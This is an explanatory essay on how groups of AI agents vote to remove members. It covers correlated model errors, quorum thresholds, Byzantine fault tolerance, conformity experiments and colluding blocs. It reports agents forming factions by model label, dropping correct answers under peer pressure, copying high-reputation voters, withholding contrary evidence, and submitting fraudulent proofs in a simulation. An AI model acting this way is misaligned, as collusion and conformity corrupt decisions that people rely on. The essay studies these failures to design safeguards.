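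In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) found high agreement between models across 27,842 questions, but almost all of the dependence disappeared after adjusting for each question's difficulty. Zinner concludes that agreement alone is not evidence of a hidden common cause. That may well be right, but it doesn't make the vote more reliable. In the trap example, the agents are independent once the kind of question is known, and the lone dissenter is still right one time in eight. A jury can't make Zinner's adjustment during a vote, because the trap questions haven't been identified.

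The Colombian bar for shared error is particularly clear because the questions have legal answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*

In a 2026 study of 15 models, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Their majority vote was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. Yet at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, so a minority was right on many of the questions the majority vote got wrong.

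How similar two models' errors are also depends on the task. Kohli's most correlated pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model, at 0.60. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which used 62 other tasks and a different measure of error, found almost no correlation between Claude and Gemini, at 0.12. A designer therefore can't rely on another study's correlations to judge whether two models are independent.

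### Eight AI reviewers and 1,404 papers

Wei and colleagues tested such panels directly on academic peer review in *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (3 December 2026). They had up to eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi, review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. They then compared the results with the human record at four stages: the independent reviews, the authors' rebuttal, the reviewers' discussion and the final decision by an area chair, the senior academic who rules on each paper.

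Individually, the models' scores agreed with those of human reviewers about as closely as the humans' scores agreed with one another. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans'. Even pooled, the eight models' reviews omitted between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. In a group that votes on its members, an agent that reported one of those weaknesses could face eight others that had all missed it.

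After the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings, according to *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of the study. The shared errors lasted through the rebuttal, the discussion and the final decision. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity, but none both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

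The researchers also had nine AI models act as area chairs. All nine disagreed with the conference's real decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. Some of that gap is expected because the real chairs had based their decisions on the same human reviews. But the 11.2% shows how often a unanimous panel can contradict the decision it is supposed to reproduce.

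The study measures agreement with human reviewers, who can be wrong. Its main count of missed weaknesses leaves out real flaws that only the models noticed. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. So the models may have been right in some of the cases that Wei and colleagues count as shared errors. The evidence that the models' judgments are correlated is stronger than the evidence that those judgments are wrong, but the correlation is what matters for judging how much eight votes are worth.

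Other papers differ on how closely AI reviewers agree. The position paper *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports a "hivemind effect" of excessive agreement among them. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers gave 150 papers average ratings that ranged from 3.95 to 8.43, and the correlation between any two reviewers' rankings was between 0.15 and 0.66. Such low agreement doesn't prove independence, because reviewers can differ in strictness and taste and still all overlook the same flaw.

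### The honest quorum problem

Engineers have long built computer systems that reach agreement by vote even when some members fail or lie. A quorum is the number of votes such a system needs to make a decision. These designs assume that every member outside the faulty group checks proposals correctly. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) points out that this assumption fails for AI agents, which can follow every rule and still misjudge a proposal.

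In their example, an operator proposes to give a software account permission to change a live system. Several AI validators, agents that vote on whether to allow an action, inspect the same request and the same evidence. They are "honest" only in the sense that they follow the procedure. Each one identifies itself properly, votes once and votes on time. The quorum approves the request, which turns out to breach the barrier the validators were there to protect.

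He and Yu prove that no method based on the votes alone can rule this out. Validators could cast the same votes on a safe proposal as on a dangerous one that they were all mistaken about, just as two answer keys fitted the same table of votes. A system therefore needs more information, such as a trusted check of the proposal itself or a measured limit on how many validators will be wrong together.

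Adding copies of one model doesn't reduce the errors that all the copies share. Suppose that in 2% of cases a flaw makes every copy approve the same bad proposal, and that there are enough copies to reach the quorum by themselves. The system then approves a bad proposal in at least 2% of cases, whether it has five copies or fifty.

If a designer does have such a limit, the number of votes required, q, has to satisfy

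f + e < q ≤ N − f − u.

N is the number of voters, and f is the number that may be dishonest. Of the honest voters, e may endorse the same wrong decision, and u may fail to support a right one. In the loan case, f was 0 and e was 5, so removal should have required at least six of the seven jurors' votes. With that threshold, the group can remove a real fabricator only if no more than one juror fails to vote for removal.

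Sometimes no threshold works. He and Yu describe a hypothetical committee of seven copies of one model, with f = 1, e = 5 and u = 2. It needs seven votes to be safe but can count on only four. In their mixed committee, e falls to 2 and u to 1. A separate condition, which prevents two conflicting decisions from both passing, requires more than four votes. The committee can count on five, so five is the only threshold that works. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a designer has to know e before choosing a threshold.

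### Measuring independence before deployment

The average correlation between pairs of agents is the obvious thing to measure, and it can mislead badly. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that it doesn't determine how often all the models fail at once. A small example makes the point. Three agents answer four yes-or-no questions, in two different groups:

| Question | Who is right in group A | Who is right in group B |
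|---|---|---|
| 1 | agents 1, 2 and 3 | nobody |
| 2 | agent 1 | agents 2 and 3 |
| 3 | agent 2 | agents 1 and 3 |
| 4 | agent 3 | agents 1 and 2 |

In both groups, every agent is right half the time and any two agents' errors are uncorrelated. But a lone dissenter is always right in group A and always wrong in group B. An operator who measured only accuracy and pairwise correlation couldn't tell the groups apart, and so wouldn't know whether expelling a lone dissenter was a mistake.

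Chen found the same gap in practice. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The size of the gap is uncertain because 17 is a small count. Once the answers have been graded, measuring joint failure directly requires no extra data.

For a group that votes on exclusion, the most useful figure is how often the dissenter is right. To measure this, an operator collects questions with known answers from the work the agents will do, has each agent answer alone, and checks how often the dissenter was right when all but one agreed. The test doesn't have to be huge. With 200 questions, the nine agents in the trap example would split eight to one about 62 times, and the dissenter would be right in about eight of those splits. Independent voters would produce almost no splits in which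 the dissenter was right. Kohli found that the estimate of effective votes stabilized after about 200 items.

But the test has to include cases that cause joint errors, and an operator may not know which cases those are. He and Yu suggest including ambiguous policies, corrupted evidence that all the agents share, and cases aimed at the weaknesses of one model family. They also recommend changing one thing at a time, such as the model, the instructions or the source of documents, to see which change reduces joint errors. The test can still miss very rare failures. If 500 test cases produce no joint failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

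The results also go out of date, so He and Yu propose that they expire after about 30 days, or immediately if anyone updates a model, a tool or the documents the agents consult. Until the operator repeats the test, the group should use a stricter threshold or refer its cases to a person.

Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) give two models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If both models accept both claims, they certainly share an error. The method misses shared errors when the models don't contradict themselves. For example, the six agents in the loan case would accept that the contract counts every month as 30 days and reject that it counts actual days.

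### When the different judge is a weaker one

A serious objection to insisting on variety is that it may require including less accurate agents. On one of Kohli's other tests, the best judge was right 84% of the time and the full panel 78%. Chen also found that, on tasks with checkable answers, combining models rarely beats using the best one.

Gorbett and colleagues give a formula that shows the trade. If two judges wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept a false claim at the rate

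p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose the first judge accepts 20% of false claims. The table compares three partners for it, using the average correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured within and across model families with one of their methods:

| Second judge | Its error rate | Correlation | Both accept a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different family, equally good | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
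| Different family, weaker | 30% | 0.26 | 10.8% |

A different judge helps a little if it is as good as the first, and does harm if it is much worse. In the study itself, which covered 15 open models, pairing judges from different model families did not consistently change how often both accepted a false claim.

Variety helps when the designer doesn't sacrifice accuracy for it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models chosen for their diversity with other groups of similar ability. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten tests. The biggest drop was on Humanity's Last Exam, with 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. The diverse groups also gave 1.2 fewer right answers per 100 on that test, because they more often failed to reach a majority. Failing to agree has both benefits and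 drawbacks when a group is choosing an answer, but it is often the better result when the group is deciding whether to expel a member. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE*, voting together, also outperformed each individual judge.

Even a clearly weaker judge can be worth including on a jury that removes agents. Suppose seven jurors from the trap example each vote according to their own answer, and removal takes five votes. If the accused agent is right about a trap question, the jury removes it 97% of the time. If three of the jurors are replaced with agents of a different kind, which are right only 65% of the time on both trap and ordinary questions, that figure falls to 56%. However, the jury also becomes less likely to remove an agent that is wrong about an ordinary question, doing so 73% of the time instead of 85%.

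In a set of 100 complaints, with 90 against agents that are wrong about ordinary questions and ten against agents that are right about traps, the mixed jury makes about four fewer wrongful removals and misses about 11 more justified ones. Whether that is better overall depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A faulty agent that stays will probably face another complaint, but a wrongly removed agent can no longer vote against the group's next shared error.

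## Deciding what voters see: identities, other votes and discussion

Nine jurors drawn from nine different models can still all vote the same way if each sees how the others voted before it decides. If the jurors see which company built each of them, they may split into camps instead. Hiding this information reduces both problems, but names also let jurors consider each other's track records, and an argument from another juror may be the only thing that saves an agent the majority has misjudged.

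### Voting by label in the exclusion game

Del Giudice and colleagues designed a game to test whether agents take sides when they know one another's model family. Groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents came from up to five families of freely downloadable models: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM. In each round, every agent names one other agent to remove and sends a message to two agents of its choice. Software removes an agent if at least two thirds of the remaining members name it (rounded down, so 16 of 25 at the start). The group wins if it shrinks to the size of its smallest family within 20 rounds, or 30 rounds for groups of 25. For example, a group of nine with three agents per family must remove six members. All agents win or lose together, and an agent loses nothing by being removed.

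The researchers changed only the labels that agents saw. Some games showed no model family names, some showed the true names, and others shuffled them, so a Qwen model might see itself labelled as a Gemma model playing alongside other Gemmas. Further games used colours instead of names. The researchers ran each configuration 50 times.

To measure factions, the researchers looked at whether agents took up the votes of those who wrote to them. For agents i and j,

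w(i → j) = (times j's next vote matched i's) / (times i wrote to j).

If agent 1 writes to agent 2 in five rounds, and agent 2 then names agent 1's target in four of them, the score is 0.8. With true labels, the average score was three to five times as high between agents of the same family as between agents of different families, counting pairs that never made contact as zero.

A standard clustering algorithm then sorted the agents into groups that tended to vote together. The last step compared these clusters with the labels, using a score called adjusted mutual information. It is about 0 if the clusters match the labels no better than chance and 1 if they match exactly. These are the averages for groups in which every family had the same number of agents:

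| Agents | Labels hidden | True labels shown | Shuffled labels: match with the label shown | Shuffled labels: match with the true family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.05 |

The agents formed factions by label even when the labels were false. Colour labels produced factions as effectively as names, and with shuffled colours in groups of nine the score reached 0.95. The agents had little way of noticing a false label. When asked which model family they belonged to, they answered correctly only 35% of the time, and when given a false label they repeated it 78% of the time. Hiding the labels prevented factions, although the messages still showed each model's writing style.

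Factions also made the groups worse at the game. Groups of nine always won when labels were hidden but won only 89% of the time when true labels were shown. In groups of 12, the success rate fell from 83% to 50%. Groups of 25 won 8% of the time with hidden labels and never with true ones.

Factions can block a vote. Suppose three families have three agents each and no agent votes against its own family. Two families can together remove the third, one member at a time. Removing anyone else then takes four of the six remaining votes, but each family has only three, so the group stops three removals short of its goal. Most labelled groups of nine did finish, so their agents must have spread the removals across families or sometimes voted against their own.

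Del Giudice and colleagues do not report how many agents the groups removed from each model family. Their excerpts from a game with shuffled labels offer only a hint. Three agents explain or cast a vote, and each names an agent with a different label from its own. One of them, a GPT-OSS model labelled as Gemma, cites nothing its proposed target had done. It proposes the removal because that would cut the "Gpt" side from three to two and leave the other factions at three.

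The game orders the agents to remove one another and has no right answer, so the target could not have been removed for being wrong. The results therefore show how factions vote, but not how often they expel a correct agent. In a variant that comes a little closer to measuring this, the agents discuss a graduate-level science question that has a right answer, then elect a leader whose answer counts as the group's. Showing the labels cut the success rate from 82% to 75% in groups of nine and from 72% to 64% in groups of 12. In one published run, a Qwen agent with the right answer backed another Qwen agent with a wrong one, on the grounds that "Qwen models are usually reliable". It then adopted the wrong answer, and the group elected the agent it had backed.

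### Why agents favour their own group

Group labels influence agents most when the agents give up nothing by acting on them. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names and had them share out points for ten rounds. Each agent then faced separate test decisions, such as dividing ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. When agents couldn't keep any points, the models that responded to labels gave their own side a median of about six extra points based on the label alone. When agents could keep points, the figure fell to about two. An agent usually gives up nothing by voting to remove a colleague, so such a vote resembles the first case, where labels had more effect.

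Once points had a cost, the agents were influenced more by what they had seen others do than by the label. Chen replaced the real histories with scripted ones. If everybody in the history had shared evenly, the agents showed almost no favouritism. If an agent's own group had favoured the other side, the agent did the same, in all 15 OpenAI models in the study.

A strong model may not start a faction but may still join one if it can see the faction's past votes. After real play, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 almost always divided the points evenly, so the exclusion game, which used much smaller models, may overstate how readily they would form factions. But after a scripted history in which each group favoured itself, Astra gave its own side 5.6 more points than the other, Sonnet gave 5.7 more, and Opus gave only 0.8 more.

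### Seeing how the others answered

Designers often show agents one another's answers, hoping that those who are right will correct those who are wrong. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested whether peers correct an agent as easily as they mislead it. Four small open models answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions alone, saw the answers of six simulated peers, and answered again.

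| | Peers split | Peers unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Model was right and switched to a wrong answer | 15.6% | 62.9% (all peers wrong) |
| Model was wrong and switched to the right answer | 32.7% | 51.5% (all peers right) |

Suppose a juror is right 80% of the time on its own. At these rates, six peers who are all right raise its accuracy to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.515 = 90%, and six who are all wrong lower it to 0.8 × (1 − 0.629) = 30%. This assumes that right peers never talk the juror out of a right answer and wrong peers never lead it to one. Showing the juror a unanimous group therefore helps on balance only if the group is right about five times as often as it is wrong.

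The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between misleading and correcting. In the split condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The right answer was therefore already the most popular, so the split condition included some of the benefit of having correct peers. Qu and colleagues also point out that the peers in their experiment gave no reasons, and that the questions a model gets wrong at first are probably harder.

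Models also differ greatly from one another, which the averages don't show. Two other experiments with unanimously wrong peers make this clearer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) used three peers. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) used seven and tested 12 open models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, counting only questions that the model could answer alone.

| Study | Wrong peers | Model | Gave in |
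|---|---|---|---|
| *Silent Dissent* | 3 | Qwen3.5-4B | 8% |
| | | Gemma | 25% |
| | | Qwen3.6-27B | 39% |
| | | Llama | 90% |
| Qu and colleagues | 6 | Gemma-2-9B | 18% |
| | | Mistral-7B | 61% |
| | | Llama-3.1-8B | 80% |
| | | Qwen2.5-7B | 96% |
| Soffer and colleagues | 7 | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| | | each of the other 11 models | 17% or less |

A model's size doesn't reliably predict whether it will resist peer pressure. The Qwen model with 27 billion parameters gave in nearly five times as often as the one with 4 billion. More peers don't always make a model more likely to give in, either. In *Silent Dissent*, Gemma gave in to three peers 25% of the time but to five only 8% of the time. A designer therefore has to test the models that will vote, with the number of peer votes they will see.

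In the loan case, suppose agents 7 and 8 see the other five jurors' votes to remove agent 9 before casting their own. If each independently gives in 90% of the time, the verdict is unanimous 81% of the time (0.9²). If each gives in 8% of the time, it is unanimous less than 1% of the time. The jurors' own first opinions are the same in both cases, so an auditor can learn little from a unanimous open vote without knowing how easily the jurors give in.

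An agent that gives in to its peers may still have the information that made it disagree. *Silent Dissent* used questions that take two steps to answer and examined the models' internal activity for the fact that links the steps. After an agent had switched to its peers' wrong answer, the original fact was still detectable. Its signal was 6% to 89% as strong as when the peers agreed with the agent, depending on the model.

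### How many allies a dissenter needs

In Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments, which Soffer and colleagues adapted for language models, people went along with an obviously wrong majority about 32% of the time, but only 5.5% of the time if one other person gave the right answer.

The language models got no such help from an ally in the majority's group. When a unanimous wrong majority belonged to the model's own group, whether that group was defined by colour, model family or being an AI, the model conformed 16.7% of the time. Adding a correct ally from the same group barely changed the rate (16.4%), while adding one from the other group raised it to 21.4%. This is a particular danger for a mixed jury with visible labels. The designer may have added an agent from a rare model family because it makes different mistakes, but that agent looks like an outsider to most of the others.

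Asking the models to reason before they answered cut conformity to an unlabelled majority from 13.3% to 6.7%, and the harmful effect of the outside ally was no longer significant. But when the models answered directly, conformity rose to 19.6% if the prompt described the wrong majority as "safety-aligned", even though it gave no evidence for this.

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to giving a number of allies. One agent made a decision after reading the answers and reasons of five peers, some of them instructed to argue for a wrong answer. Most models' accuracy held up with one or two such peers but collapsed with three. Qwen2.5 7B, one of the smallest models, became less accurate with just one. The more capable models were often unaffected by a small minority of wrong peers,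 but their accuracy fell more steeply once those peers became a majority. With five wrong peers, Gemma3 12B was right less than 10% of the time.

So a juror in that experiment usually needed at least three of its five peers to be honest. By then, a correct dissenter is no longer in the minority and hardly needs to persuade anyone. Most of the models in these conformity experiments are small or outdated, and newer ones may resist conformity better, but Ko and colleagues found a similar weakness when a model that reasons at length made the decision.

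Other agents' verdicts can also change whether an agent punishes anyone. In one of Chen's tests, agents could give up a point to disavow a group member who had cheated, and nearly all of them did so on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. When the rest of the group excused the cheater, the share that did so fell by 56 to 81 percentage points on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o3.

### When discussion helps

Discussion lets a dissenter explain why it disagrees, which a bare vote does not. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested the least promising kind of group, ten copies of the same small model with no assigned roles. The copies exchanged reasoning for three rounds on hard mathematics and knowledge questions, then voted. Compared with having agents check their own work in isolation, debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and was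 no more accurate, and sometimes less.

They traced the failures to three causes, whose importance varied by model. Agents adopted the most common answer up to 85.5% of the time. Other agents' reasoning led agents to abandon up to 70% of the answers that had been correct. The final vote also discarded correct answers that an agent had produced, which lowered accuracy by up to 32 percentage points. Reducing contact between agents didn't solve the problem, since conformity was already high when each agent saw only two others.

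Copies of one model share many errors before they debate, so they have few differences to learn from. The study covers only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and it doesn't show that discussion fails in a mixed or more capable group.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer a simple mathematical model of when discussion helps. An agent that disagrees with the majority it sees can go along with it in public, which happens with probability c. Having done so, it comes to hold the majority's answer in private too, with probability a. Otherwise it says what it thinks, and the open disagreement makes agents reconsider. Let γ be the net rate at which reconsidering turns wrong beliefs into right ones. When nearly everyone is wrong, the correct minority is multiplied in each round by

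1 − c × a + (1 − c) × γ.

It grows if this figure is above 1, which means that c has to be below a critical rate

c* = γ / (γ + a).

Suppose γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, so the critical rate is 0.6/1.1, or about 55%. The correct minority grows by 16% per round if agents hide their disagreement 40% of the time, but shrinks by 17% per round if they hide it 70% of the time, strengthening the wrong consensus.

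The researchers tested this with nine language models on tasks where agents had to pool their private clues to find the answer. Agents could state a recommendation and share at most one clue per round. As predicted, discussion helped less the further the agents' rate of hiding disagreement rose above the critical rate. Agents spoke up more when told to answer honestly and less when told to value cohesion. Forcing them to go along with the majority every time removed nearly all the benefit of discussion.

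Models that reason before answering hid their disagreement less often but benefited less from discussion. They more readily adopted the majority's answer in private, and tended to share clues that supported their own answer and withhold contrary ones. Switching reasoning off increased the gain from discussion. Soffer and colleagues found that reasoning halves conformity, which seems to conflict with these results. However, their models saw a list of bare answers once, while those of Mansuri and colleagues exchanged messages over several rounds. Reasoning may help a model resist a list of other votes without making it open to a minority's evidence.

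### Sealed ballots revealed together

The most direct defence against copying is the sealed ballot. One way to seal votes is called commit-reveal, and it works in three steps:

1. Each juror combines its vote with a long random number and publishes a "hash" of the two. A hash is a short code that is easy to compute from the original but practically impossible to reverse.
2. Once every juror has published a code, they all publish their votes and random numbers.
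3. Software recomputes each code and rejects any vote that doesn't match.

The code commits a juror to its vote without revealing it. A juror has only two or three possible votes, so without the random number anyone could compute the code for each and see which matched. Johnson also allows a simpler version in which software holds the votes until the deadline. That is enough if everyone can trust whoever runs the software.

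In Johnson's simulation of a shared knowledge base, sealing the votes helped more than any other single feature. It raised the share of accepted entries that were good from 74.4% to 82.6%, and from 72.1% to 80.7% in a population with more dishonest agents. Weighting votes by reputation added 3.2 percentage points in the first population and 6.9 in the second. The simulated discussion made no significant difference.

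The size of this effect depends on the simulated agents' scripts. One agent in ten is a "sycophant" that copies the voter with the highest reputation whenever it can see the votes. If five reviewers are chosen at random, about 41% of panels (1 − 0.9^5) include at least one sycophant. The simulation therefore estimates the harm from copying if a tenth of voters copy, but it doesn't measure how many language models actually copy. Some models in the conformity experiments gave in so often that the real benefit could be larger.

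Johnson also replayed about 200,000 human ratings from Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X. Sealing the votes made almost no difference there, as expected, since those raters can't easily see one another's ratings anyway.

The simulation never used the sanctions, so it can't show how often agents would be wrongly removed. Johnson's results do list between 3% and 7% of honest or malfunctioning agents as wrongly sanctioned. But the same percentages appear in the runs with sanctions switched off, so they can't reflect penalties that the sanctions imposed.

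Sealed ballots stop jurors from copying one another during a vote, but they don't help if the jurors already share a mistake or agreed on a verdict beforehand.

### What hiding information costs

Hiding identities also hides past conduct, which the stronger models can use well. In another of Chen's scripted histories, a member of the agent's own group had been stingy towards it and a member of the other group had been generous. Eleven of the 15 OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider, and the four smallest favoured their own group. When one agent cheated, 14 of the 15 models cut its points to zero, but uninvolved members of its group lost less than a point. This suggests that most of the models can hold an individual responsible without punishing its whole group.

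Replacing names with fresh aliases prevents agents from connecting one another with past actions. In Chen's study, favouritism vanished on nearly every model for this reason when agents saw aliases and no labels. Voters in this position also can't tell whether an agent's mistake is its first or one of many.

A designer can avoid much of this loss by hiding agents' identities while still using information about them. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend showing agents only descriptions of relevant abilities, while the software that coordinates them keeps the model names for audits. The operator can then still choose jurors from different model families without telling them. The software could also show the jury how often the accused agent's earlier work was correct when checked against known answers. A reputation score like Johnson's would be less useful, because it rewards siding with the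 majority.

Sealed votes have a similar drawback if they replace discussion. In the loan case, agents 7 and 8 know that the contract counts actual days, but a sealed vote gives them no chance to tell the others. Soffer and colleagues suggest having each agent commit to an answer before it sees any others, and only then opening the discussion.

For removals, a designer could turn this into two sealed ballots. The loan jury first votes five to two for removal. Without seeing that count, the jurors then read the contract clause and both calculations, discuss them and vote again. If one of the five changed its vote, agent 9 would again be saved. If agents 7 and 8 give in instead, the second count is seven to zero, but the first ballot still shows that two jurors disagreed when they judged alone.

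The designer could also require a removal to pass both ballots. Conformity then couldn't produce a conviction that the jurors hadn't already reached separately, but a good argument could still prevent one. However, a guilty agent would survive if the decisive evidence came out only in the discussion, and the complainant would have to file again with that evidence attached. None of these experiments tested such a rule on votes to remove an agent.

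The last decision is who sees the individual votes after the verdict. Johnson notes that publishing them makes voters accountable but exposes them to retaliation. Retaliation is a serious risk in a group that can remove its members, because a juror that defends an unpopular agent may be the next one accused. One compromise is an anonymous ballot in which each juror can verify that the software counted its vote. Another is to show the names only to an auditor, who needs them to check whether the same agents keep voting together.

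## Setting the jury and the threshold against a dishonest bloc

Sealed ballots don't protect against jurors that agreed on a verdict in advance. A designer can still choose how many agents sit on the jury, how the software picks them and how many votes it takes to remove an agent. The best settings depend on the size of the dishonest bloc, which the designer rarely knows. Most designs therefore start by assuming a maximum size, and the best-known such limit is much older than language models.

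### Why f liars call for 3f + 1 members

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) described the problem as a story about Byzantine generals who surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. A solution has to meet two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

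Three members can't guarantee that the honest ones will agree if one of them is a traitor. Lecture notes from Imperial College London explain why by comparing two cases, which also apply to agents. In both, agent 1 tells agents 2 and 3 whether to keep or remove a colleague, and agents 2 and 3 then tell each other what they heard.

- In case A, agent 1 is honest and tells both to remove the colleague. Agent 3 lies to agent 2 and reports that the instruction was to keep it.
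- In case B, agent 1 is the liar. It tells agent 2 to remove the colleague and agent 3 to keep it, and agent 3 truthfully reports this.

In both cases, agent 2 receives "remove" from agent 1 and "keep" from agent 3. It has to follow agent 1 in case A, and because the messages are the same, it must also follow agent 1 in case B. But in case B agent 3 receives "keep" from agent 1 and "remove" from agent 2, so by the same reasoning it follows agent 1 and keeps the colleague, and the two honest agents act on different instructions.

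A fourth agent solves the problem. Each of the three recipients tells the other two what it heard, and each follows the majority of the three versions it has. If one recipient lies, each of the other two has two true versions and one false one. If agent 1 is the liar, the three recipients are honest, so they compare the same three versions and reach the same decision.

The result extends to larger groups because each of the three agents could act as f members. A method that worked for 3f members with f liars would therefore also work for three members with one liar, which is impossible. So a group needs at least four members to tolerate one liar, seven to tolerate two and ten to tolerate three.

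Counting votes gives the same limit. Suppose there are n voters, f of them may lie, and a decision takes q votes. The liars may refuse to vote, so q can be at most n − f, or they could block everything. They may also tell some members that they voted for removal and others that they voted against. Two opposite decisions with q votes each must have at least 2q − n voters in common. If liars could account for all of these, both decisions could pass, so the rule also needs

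2q − n > f.

Setting q at its maximum, n − f, turns this condition into n > 3f. The seven jurors in the loan case could tolerate two liars, but only if the threshold were exactly five votes. With three liars, no threshold works, because q would have to be more than five but could be at most four.

This limit applies when liars can tell different members different things. They can't if a trusted program collects the ballots and publishes a single count. A group of 2f + 1 members is then enough, because its honest majority can win a simple majority vote, but the result depends on the program and whoever runs it being trustworthy.

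The two conditions guarantee only agreement. If agent 1 honestly misreads the loan contract and tells the others to charge $10,000, a perfect solution to the generals' problem ensures that every honest agent charges $10,000.

### How often a bloc captures a jury

Large groups usually can't ask everyone to judge every case, so software draws a jury at random. Suppose it draws 11 agents, and removal takes a simple majority of six. Members of the bloc always vote together, and honest jurors always vote correctly. The bloc captures the jury if it gets at least six seats. If its share of the group is s, the chance of that is

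Σ C(11, k) × s^k × (1 − s)^(11 − k), summed over k from 6 to 11.

This is the formula from Condorcet's jury theorem, with the bloc's share in place of a voter's accuracy. It gives the following chances of capture:

| Jurors | Bloc holds 30% of the group | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| 11 | 8% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 25 | 2% | 15% | 50% | 85% |

Larger juries help when the bloc holds less than half of the group and hurt when it holds more. At exactly half, jury size makes no difference.

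The formula treats each seat as an independent draw. In a fixed group of 100 agents with 30 in the bloc, the bloc's chance of capturing an 11-member jury is 6.6% rather than 7.8%, because each bloc member chosen for the jury leaves fewer in the pool.

Honest jurors' mistakes affect the result more than this correction does. If each honest juror independently votes to remove an innocent agent 10% of the time, a 30% bloc succeeds in removing that agent in 18% of cases, up from 8% when honest jurors make no mistakes. The bloc would succeed even more often if honest jurors tended to make the same mistakes.

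If the rules allow it, the bloc can also file a new complaint against the same agent after each acquittal. An 8% chance of conviction per jury then grows to 56% over ten complaints. Requiring new evidence for a second complaint would prevent this, but it would also protect a cheater whose friends controlled the first jury.

### What a higher threshold costs

A higher threshold makes it harder for the bloc to remove honest agents, but also harder for honest agents to remove members of the bloc. In the table below, the first figure in each cell is the chance that an 11-member jury removes an innocent agent that the bloc has accused. The second is the chance that it removes a bloc member caught cheating.

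| Votes needed | Bloc holds 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 11 | 8% / 92% | 25% / 75% | 50% / 50% | 75% / 25% |
| 7 of 11 | 2% / 79% | 10% / 53% | 27% / 27% | 53% / 10% |
| 8 of 11 | 0.4% / 57% | 3% / 30% | 11% / 11% | 30% / 3% |
| 9 of 11 | 0.1% / 31% | 0.6% / 12% | 3% / 3% | 12% / 0.6% |

Against a 50% bloc, raising the threshold from six votes to eight cuts wrongful removals from 50% to 11%, but it cuts removals of cheaters by the same amount. No threshold can make the jury more likely to remove a cheater than an honest agent, because the two sides are the same size and their votes count equally.

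Against a 30% bloc, a group can protect honest agents and still remove most cheaters by requiring two separately drawn juries to each vote for removal by simple majority. An innocent agent is then removed 0.6% of the time, almost as rarely as with a single jury and a threshold of eight, but the group removes 85% of cheaters instead of 57%. An automatic appeal to a fresh jury would have this effect, though each removal would require 22 jurors instead of 11. The rule protects honest agents less well against a 50% bloc, which would win both votes 25% of the time.

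As juries get larger, their make-up comes closer to that of the whole group. A threshold then protects honest agents if the bloc's share of the group is below it, and lets honest agents remove cheaters if the honest share is above it. With a threshold of two thirds, both conditions hold only while the bloc is less than one third of the group. If the bloc's share is between one third and two thirds, neither side can remove the other. Emergence World's 70% rule gives a bloc a veto at a smaller share, just over 30% of the vote.

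### One hundred agents and 71 conjectures

Google DeepMind's *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, posted on 4 December 2026, tested what happens when a bloc reaches about half of the group. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026), the simulated system had 100 agents working on 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean 4, a language in which software can check whether a proof is valid. Most agents ran on Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Argon. The researchers ran more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions.

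Without governance mechanisms, fraudulent proofs made up 44% to 50% of all proofs, and invalid material built up in the agents' shared library. In tests with the mechanisms in place, the system retracted every fraudulent proof, expelled every offending agent, and sanctioned no honest agents. The researchers hadn't specifically told the agents to monitor one another.

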